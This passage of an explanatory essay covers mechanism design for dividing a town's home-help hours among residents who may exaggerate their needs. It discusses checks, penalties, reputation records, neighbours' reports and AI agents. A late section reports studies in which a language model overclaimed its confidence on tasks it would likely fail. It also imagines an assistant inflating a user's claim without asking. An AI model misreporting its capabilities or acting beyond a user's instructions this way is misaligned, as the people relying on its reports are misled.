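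Suppose a visit costs as much as one hour of help, and exposing a false claim saves 10 hours. Like the insurers in Bourgeon and Picard's model, an agent that has not committed to checking will visit only if the expected saving covers the cost, which requires at least one claim in ten to be false. In equilibrium exactly one in ten is false, and the agent visits just often enough that overclaimers do equally well by lying or telling the truth. With a penalty of 40 hours, it visits one claimant in five. Raising the penalty to 90 hours halves the number of visits, but one claim in ten is still false, because the penalty doesn't change what a visit costs the agent or what exposing a false claim saves. A town that wants fewer lies could instead make visits cheaper, or hire an outside inspector on a contract that fixes the number of visits.

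Sadakane and Tam (2022), in *Cheap talk and Lie detection*, reach a similar conclusion in a model where the sender always wants to seem to have as high a value as possible. Without commitment, checking helps the receiver only if some senders go on lying. In the equilibrium that is best for the receiver, senders with high values make precise, true claims, senders with low values copy them, and the receiver checks these claims at random. Senders in the middle make a vague but true claim, which the receiver never checks. The information that checks uncover is worth only as much as the checks cost, so the receiver benefits only because checking deters some lies.

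A check that reveals less can deter more lying. Suppose liars need 2 hours on average, and the agent catches a resident who needs 8 hours claiming 16. If the check reveals only that the claim is false, the agent treats the resident as a typical liar and gives them 2 hours. If it reveals the true need, the resident gets 8 hours, the same as for telling the truth, and so loses nothing by lying. Sadakane and Tam find that, at the same cost, the less revealing check is better for the receiver. But if Ana had inflated her claim only to offset a discount, the agent would give her 2 hours instead of the 10 she needs.

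### When penalties are limited

A decent town would not punish a false claim by taking 90 hours of help from someone who depends on it. In *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017) consider a receiver who awards a single prize, then learns the truth about the winner, and can take back only part of the prize's value. For example, the receiver might award a day-centre place for a year, discover 60% of the way through that the winner lied, and withdraw the place, in which case the liar has still had 60% of the prize.

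If the place simply went to the highest claim, everyone would claim the maximum. People with small needs have almost no chance of winning honestly, so they gain by lying for a fair chance of 60% of the prize. People with moderate needs then have to do the same, followed by people with large needs, and the agent ends up choosing at random.

To keep people honest, the agent has to give those who report the smallest needs at least 60% as much chance of winning as those who report the largest. With few applicants, the best rule is to limit claims to a range between a minimum and a maximum and pick the highest, breaking ties at random. With many applicants, the agent sets a threshold, shortlists everyone who claims to be above it and some of those who don't, and picks the winner at random from the shortlist.

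Suppose the 20 neediest of 100 applicants are above the bar. The agent shortlists all 20 and 48 (60%) of the other 80. The chance that one of the neediest 20 wins is then 29%, compared with 20% in a plain lottery. If the agent could take back 90% of the prize, it would need to shortlist only eight of the other 80, and the chance would rise to 71%.

Weak penalties therefore hurt people in great need, who lose places to people who openly said they need less. The agent also has to keep its promise when the draw produces such a winner, and Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk assume it does.

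### Comparing reporters with themselves

A receiver that deals with the same reporters repeatedly can learn how each one reports. The US Marine Corps does this with fitness reports, in which officers mark the Marines they supervise. It gives each report a *relative value*, which compares it with the reports the same officer has written about other Marines of the same rank. A report equal to the officer's average gets 90, and the officer's highest gets 100.

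Suppose a strict officer's marks average 3, with a high of 4, and a lenient officer's marks average 5, with a high of 6. A 3.5 from the strict officer has a relative value of 95, while a 5 from the lenient one has a relative value of 90. Other officers' generosity doesn't hurt the strict officer's Marines, so the strict officer has no discount to make up for. Raising every mark achieves nothing because the average rises too, and raising one Marine's mark makes the others look worse.

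Like normalising ratings, this method removes real differences, because an officer who commands exceptionally good Marines will have a high average and look lenient.

The method is less useful for people who report on themselves. Ana reports 10 hours every week, while a neighbour needs 5 hours but reports 15 every week. Each report matches its author's average, so their histories look equally consistent. The agent can tell them apart only if it has checked some of their past claims. It could then credit Ana's reports in full and the neighbour's at a third. MedPAC's proposal is similar: it would cut each Medicare plan's scores according to how heavily that plan codes.

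#### Reporters without a record

New reporters have no record to show that their claims are accurate. The Marine Corps does not calculate a relative value until an officer has written at least three reports on Marines of the same rank. The agent might start every newcomer at the town's average factor of 0.8 and give that starting point as much weight as four checks. If every check confirms Ana's claims, her factor rises to 0.9 after four checks and 0.95 after twelve. Until she has built up that record, the agent still discounts her accurate claims, so she still has a reason to inflate.

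People with bad records may also try to register again as newcomers. The neighbour whose claims the agent credits at a third would do much better under a new name, starting at 0.8. If half of all new registrations came from honest people and half from returning overclaimers who report three times their need, the right average factor for newcomers would be 0.5. Honest newcomers would then be credited with only half of what they accurately claim. Requiring an identity document would make re-registering harder, but it would also exclude people who do not have one.

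A person can also benefit from building a good record and then using it for one large lie. Suppose a trusted resident who needs 10 hours gets 2 more hours a week than a newcomer with the same need, and expects to stay in town for another 20 weeks. Without the record, the resident would lose 40 hours over that time, so if nothing else were at risk, the resident would gain from a false claim worth more than 40 hours. Someone about to move away would gain from even a small lie.

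The agent can limit this by accepting only modest claims on the strength of a good record, and checking any claim that would gain the reporter more than the record is worth to them. An honest resident with a sudden emergency then has to wait for a visit when they most need help quickly. Judging people by their records can also encourage understatement, because a caseworker who wants the agent's trust may play down a client's need, as Morris's adviser does.

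### Asking the neighbours

Neighbours may know things that would take a visitor weeks to find out. Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, tested how useful such knowledge is and how honestly people report it among small-business owners in the Indian state of Maharashtra. Groups of about five neighbours ranked one another by how much each would gain from a $100 grant, and the researchers then awarded grants at random. On average, a grant raised monthly profits by 9.4% of its value, but the increase was between 24% and 30% for owners whose neighbours had ranked them in the top third.

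The neighbours gave those rankings when nothing depended on them. They also ranked one another's profits, income and assets, and the researchers told half of the participants that these answers would affect who got a grant. Among that half, the correlation between the reports and the truth was 27% to 35% lower. It is uncertain whether predictions of who would gain most from a grant would have lost as much accuracy, because the researchers collected those only when nothing was at stake.

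In the working paper by Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2020), the 1,345 participants tended to rank family members and close friends too high. Some may also have ranked poorer neighbours too high to help them, because whoever the group ranked as best off got extra chances of a grant. Having participants rank the group from top to bottom did not detectably reduce the distortion, compared with letting them place several people in the same fifth of the community. So forcing people to put somebody last, which is the main attraction of rankings, may not be enough to keep them honest.

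The researchers also offered some groups money for truthful answers. Because they could not check every answer directly, they asked participants for their own view and a prediction of what others would say, then calculated payments by comparing these answers across the group. They did not explain the formula, but told participants that people who reported their true beliefs would earn an extra 100 rupees on average, about two-thirds of a day's wage.

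When grants were at stake and participants answered privately, payments more than doubled the accuracy of what they said about one another, though the estimate is imprecise. Across private and public sessions, payments restored almost all of the accuracy lost when grants were at stake, but this result narrowly missed conventional statistical significance. Answering in front of neighbours improved accuracy only when nothing was at stake. Participants might have behaved differently once they had seen how the payments worked.

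Payments did not make people's reports about themselves more accurate. But even with grants at stake, those self-reports were about as accurate as unpaid neighbours' private reports about one another when nothing was at stake. Replacing Ana's own account with her neighbours' therefore might not help, though their reports could be useful alongside hers. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reanalysed the experiment and found one minor coding error that did not change the overall conclusions.

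Paying people to report on each other can also discourage reports when they think it wrong to be paid for harming someone. Fiorin (2021) found this effect after asking 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education to report confidentially on their colleagues' attendance. Ana's neighbours might accept money for confirming that she is ill, but refuse it for revealing that Ben is not.

### Making people apply

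A receiver can also screen out some weak claims by making people queue, travel or fill in a form. This works when applying is equally hard for everyone and people with greater needs gain more from the help. Suppose each hour of help is worth one point and the form takes three points of effort. A resident who needs 2 hours won't apply, but one who needs 12 will. If exhaustion raises the effort to 13 points for the resident who needs 12 hours, that resident won't apply either, while a healthy neighbour who needs 5 hours will.

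Vivi Alatas and co-authors tested an application requirement in 400 Indonesian villages where the government was selecting households for a cash-transfer programme. In some villages households had to apply, while in others officials considered them automatically, using the same asset test. The households that received the money were substantially poorer where people had to apply, mostly because better-off households that expected to fail the test did not apply. Making the application slightly more burdensome did not improve the selection further.

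The asset test seems to have been essential. Suppose a household gains 100 points from the benefit and loses 10 by applying. A better-off household with a 5% chance of passing the test can expect a benefit of only 5 points, so it doesn't apply. A poor household with a 60% chance can expect 60, so it applies. Without the test, both would get the full 100 points, so both would apply. If the test stayed but applying meant losing 70 points, even the poor household wouldn't apply.

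The effort itself is also wasted, since nobody benefits when Ana spends an afternoon in a queue. In the models that Ben-Porath and colleagues review, a receiver may therefore accept a less accurate choice to spare people the effort. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk cite a result by Chakravarty and Kaplan that a plain lottery is sometimes best.

### Who bears the error

A uniform discount costs the receiver very little and leaves honest people to make up for the false claims. The alternatives divide the burden differently:

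| Design | What honest people can lose | When overclaimers still gain | What the receiver pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks with a penalty | Help, if a check is wrong | When nobody checks them | Visits, including those that find nothing |
| Favoured claimant | The prize, if they need it more but fall below the threshold | Never, if checks are accurate | Checks on the strongest claims |
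| Shortlist with limited penalties | The prize, if the draw picks someone who needs it less | Never, if the receiver keeps to the rule | A less accurate choice |
| The reporter's own record | Help, while they are new | When one large lie is worth more than the record | Keeping records and checking past claims |
| Neighbours' reports | Help, if they have few friends | When friends vouch for them | Collecting reports and paying for accuracy |
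| Application costs | Time, or all help if they cannot manage the application | When applying is easy and nobody tests the claim | Processing applications |

Overclaiming leaves people worse off than honesty only when the receiver can punish them or they have a record worth keeping. Otherwise, the receiver must either spend more on checks or let some people get too much. A town that can make only a few visits could visit the residents with the largest claims and credit small claims in full. It would lose some hours to small exaggerations, but Ana's neighbour who needs 4 hours would get all 4 by telling the truth.

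## AI agents that act on reported needs

The town's receiver is an AI agent, but a caseworker with a calculator could have applied every rule so far. Software changes how these rules work in practice, and it also changes the reports, because residents can use AI to write them.

### One person or several

An AI agent that serves only Ana has no reason to discount what she says. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* models this case as a signalling game. A person sends an assistant a list of choices between options, and the assistant uses the list to estimate what the person values. It then carries out a new option, leaves things as they are, or asks the person to decide. Because the assistant and the person have the same payoff, a false list could only lead the assistant to an outcome the person likes less.

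People whose choices contain random errors are an exception. Suppose Ana would be better off with morning visits but knows that she would pick the afternoon if the assistant asked her on the day. Judged by that momentary preference, her best message is one that makes the assistant rank afternoons higher too. The researchers expect this incentive to disappear when the two interact repeatedly, but leave the proof for later work.

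The result also assumes that the assistant interprets the message correctly. If it multiplied all of Ana's claims by 0.8 in case she was exaggerating, she would again do best by reporting 12.5 hours, even though they share the goal of her getting 10. An assistant that is unsure can ask her instead of discounting her claims. In 1,000 simulations, assistants that tracked their uncertainty about the person's preferences sometimes asked, but one that kept only a single best guess never did.

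An example in the same paper shows the limits of the result. An employee of an online shop uses an AI assistant to decide whether to refund a customer who reports a defective product. The employee and the assistant have the same goal, so the employee has no reason to mislead it. The customer wants the money and may be lying. The assistant can recommend a refund, a refusal, or having the product sent back for inspection. If the refund is €10 and the return costs €2, inspection saves money when more than one in five such claims is false.

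When several people compete for the same help, even an agent that tries to maximize their total benefit gives each of them a reason to exaggerate. Suppose each resident states a number *w* for how much help matters to them, and the agent assumes that *h* hours are worth *w* × ln *h*, so each extra hour helps less than the last. The agent then maximizes the total by dividing its 80 hours in proportion to *w*. If the residents state the ten numbers from the original example, each gets 0.8 hours per point, the same kind of proportional discount as before. Ana can again get more hours at the other residents' expense by stating a higher number.

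### What software changes for the receiver

A resident who might meet any of a hundred caseworkers can't be sure how a claim will be received. If a certain phrase would persuade one caseworker in ten to add 2 hours, it gains a resident 0.2 hours on average, which is hardly enough to justify learning it. If the phrase persuades the town's only agent, it gains 2 hours for everyone who learns it. Ana reported 11.8 hours instead of 12.5 because she was unsure of the factor, and a single policy also removes that doubt.

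An agent can also re-estimate its discount more often. When everyone in the earlier town compensated in full, the average claim passed six times the true need after nine revisions. That would take nine years if the town revised its discount once a year, but nine days if an agent revised it every night and residents adjusted their claims as quickly. Residents with their own AI assistants might do so.

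However, software makes it easier for the town to keep a promise about how much weight it will give to residents' reports. The town can publish a numerical rule, fix it for a year and let residents test it on invented cases. If a language model reads free text, there may be no short rule to publish, and residents will try different wordings to learn which ones affect its output. The town could still replace the model as soon as the promised weight started to look too low.

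Zhang, Parasnis and Amin (2026), in *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents*, rely on withholding information instead. They study a planner who sets public prices for several activities, such as subsidies for different kinds of research, by questioning a few firms at a time. On a network of 317,080 researchers, their method needed at least 316 times fewer exchanges than other distributed methods. A firm could misstate its costs to shift the prices in its favour. But whether it should seem more or less keen on an activity depends on how much it benefits from other firms' work, and it can't work that out without knowing the network. Zhang and colleagues report that versions of their method induce truthful answers. Withholding information would not do much to prevent overclaiming for home help, because people who overclaim always know to overstate their need.

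An agent that forgets each conversation treats everyone as a newcomer, so it keeps discounting Ana's claims no matter how many visits have confirmed them. An agent that keeps records can still misread them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* points out that someone forced to choose between options they cannot compare may choose differently on different occasions. If Ana ranks washing above company one week and below it the next, the agent could mistake her indecision for dishonesty.

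### When anyone can write a convincing claim

Before chatbots, a detailed and well-aimed application took some effort, so it told the reader something about the writer. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, measured what happened to that information on Freelancer.com, where employers hire people for short online jobs. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications, and compared the periods before and after the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Written applications mattered there because employers get around 60 of them within minutes and struggle to tell good workers from bad, as Galdin explains in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*

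Galdin and Silbert used a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, to score applications on nine questions, such as whether the applicant had read the job details and understood the job's goal. The five questions about tailoring counted double, and applications that nearly copied the worker's other applications got no points on those five questions.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
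| Average time spent on an application | 1.47 minutes | 1.08 minutes |
| Average score out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that would help an applicant as much as a score one standard deviation higher | $25.67 | $14.85 |

The last three "after" figures cover jobs posted from 26 March 2024. The fall in the bottom row understates the change, because scores also became more spread out. By the study's estimates, each extra point was worth about $9 to an applicant before and about $3 after.

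In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on an application wrote a more tailored one, and this also held among applications by the same person. Among applications written with the platform's own AI tool, those that took longer scored lower. A high score also stopped predicting that a worker would complete the job successfully.

Jobs and workers may have changed for other reasons, so Galdin and Silbert built a model of the earlier market and removed only the information in written applications. In this simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to charge more, and employers could learn little about their ability from ratings and other visible characteristics, so they lost work when competition shifted to price. The simulation is an extreme case because employers in 2024 still placed some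 value on tailored applications.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the AI tool on the same platform. Workers with access to it wrote more tailored letters and were more likely to hear back from employers, and the letters of weaker writers improved most. They conclude that letters have become less informative, but find no evidence of a change in overall matching rates or wages. This is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which the share of jobs filled fell by only 1.5%. Less informative letters can lead employers to hire the wrong people while still filling almost as many jobs.

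Readers may respond by discounting text they think a machine wrote. In *Labor market signals* (2026), recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on high-quality letters written by people. If the town's agent also favoured writing by people, it would penalise a resident with arthritis who dictates the form to a chatbot.

The researcher Bo Cowgill argues in a podcast episode, *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, that generative AI can make signals less or more informative, depending on the conditions. Both could happen in the town under Frankel and Kartik's model. In their example with equal variation in need and gaming ability, the squared error at the fixed-point rule was 0.32. If AI tools let everyone inflate three times as easily, and people still differ as much in gaming ability, the error rises to 0.60. But the tools may also help the resident who dislikes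 forms write as well as the one with the knowledgeable cousin. If they cut the differences in gaming ability to a quarter, the error falls to 0.24 even though everyone inflates more easily, because the agent can subtract exaggeration that everyone shares.

### Language models that report for people

Residents might also let an AI system decide what to claim. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash act for job seekers, students and parents. In each trial, five applicants ranked five places, and everyone knew everyone else's true preferences. Each applicant's model received the applicant's true ranking and could submit a different one.

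| Rule | Is the truth always best? | Truthful rankings, language models | Truthful rankings, people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance: places hold applicants provisionally until nobody has a better offer to make | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version: also cancels claims that block others without helping the claimant | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Random order: applicants take turns to pick | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |

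The first two rows compare the same sets of preferences, while the third is a looser comparison because the instructions differed.

The models behaved very differently under the Boston mechanism, a rule once common in school admissions. Schools using it accept applicants permanently in each round, so someone who uses their first choice on a popular school may find their second choice full. The models often misreported their preferences, and those that did tended to get a place at least as good as if everybody had been truthful. Other applicants did worse as a result.

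The models were truthful mainly when the truth helped the applicant, so the high rates of truthfulness in the table are weak evidence that they value honesty. Such assistants would probably inflate their claims to an agent that divides hours in proportion to claims, although Hoshino and colleagues tested rankings, not stated amounts. The models did not follow incentives perfectly. Under top trading cycles, another rule that rewards truth, Gemini's rate of truthfulness was mostly between 70% and 90%. Under the efficiency-adjusted rule, misreporting often backfired. The models were also less truthful when the applicants were job seekers than when they were students or parents, though the rules were identical.

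Sometimes the AI system reports on itself. In *The Confidence Game*, an AI agent tells a user how confident it is of succeeding at a task, then earns a fee if the user hands it the task. Honest reporting cannot be an equilibrium, because if the user believed every report, a failure would look like bad luck and the agent could overclaim without harming its reputation. An agent that expects to fail can also have a reason to understate its confidence, because the user then does the task and never sees the agent fail.

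When the researchers put a language model in this position and told it its true chances of success, it claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. A user who discounts the reports correctly can recover only 29% of what a trusting user loses, because the user can no longer tell from the reports which tasks the agent can do.

A resident's assistant could have a similar incentive to exaggerate if its developer earns more when people find it effective. It might then inflate Ana's claim beyond 10 hours without asking her, and the town's agent would receive a more-seeking report even though Ana is need-seeking.

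### Feedback that shapes the agent

People can also influence an agent before it receives any claims, through the judgements that developers use to train it. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) asked whose judgements developers collect, how developers combine them, and how the judgements people express relate to what they prefer. Standard training treats the judgements as noisy readings of a single true standard, although the people giving them may really disagree. In one of the paper's examples, 23 people rank three options, and three well-known voting rules each pick a different winner.

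That example also shows how strategic feedback can work. Under one of the rules, the Borda count, an option gets 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. Option C beats option B 25 points to 24. Nine of the 23 people rank B first, C second and A last. If two of them falsely rank C last, B wins 24 to 23.

A year later, *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* proved that removing the incentive to misreport generally reduces performance somewhat. A small example suggests why. Suppose ten people rate two possible answers from an AI system. Nine give the first answer 6 and the second 5, while the tenth gives them 0 and 10. The second answer wins on average, by 5.5 to 5.4. If the developer had only asked which answer each person preferred, the first would have won by nine to one. That result would be better if the tenth person was exaggerating, but possibly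 bad if the first answer would seriously harm that person. Conitzer and colleagues suggest letting people choose how to give feedback, but anyone who wants to exaggerate could then choose the format that allows the most exaggeration.

### Crediting everyone or discounting everyone

None of these studies measures the whole loop of discounting and inflation with an AI agent as the receiver, so the comparison below is only arithmetic. It uses the original eight honest residents and two overclaimers but, unlike the table at the start, lets them adapt to each rule.

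| The agent's rule | Ana, who needs 10, gets | Total shortfall of the eight honest residents | Visits a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill every claim in full until the hours run out, with the overclaimers first in line | 10, or as little as 0 if she is late | 20 | 0 |
| Divide the hours in proportion to claims | 8 | 14 | 0 |
| Cap everyone at 9 hours | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Visit everyone who claims more than 6 hours, then apply a common cap | 9.75 | 5 | 6 |
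| The same, but visit people with confirmed records one week in three | 10 | 3 | 2 on average |

Crediting every claim costs honest people the most, and only under the last three rules can they simply tell the truth.

Under the fourth rule, visits are assumed to be always accurate and to take half an hour each from the agent's stock. An overclaimer who falsely claims more than 6 hours gets only the 5 they need, so both overclaimers claim 6 and gain an hour each. Those 2 extra hours and the 3 spent on visits leave the honest residents 5 hours short in total. If each visit took a full hour, the common cap would fall to 9 hours and the honest residents would be no better off than without visits. An AI agent could therefore help most by making checks quicker, for example by reading a nurse's notes with the resident's permission.

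For the same reason, the agent should give no extra hours for persuasive writing. If "10 hours" and three moving paragraphs asking for 10 hours get the same response, residents gain nothing by having a chatbot make their requests more eloquent. The paragraphs may still contain facts that a visitor can check, such as a recent fall.

The fifth rule needs an agent that remembers people between conversations. The rule gives Ana everything she needs, but the two residents who need 12 hours still get only 10.5. People's needs may also change while the agent still trusts their earlier claims. Someone who needed 12 hours after an operation could recover and go on claiming them until the next visit.
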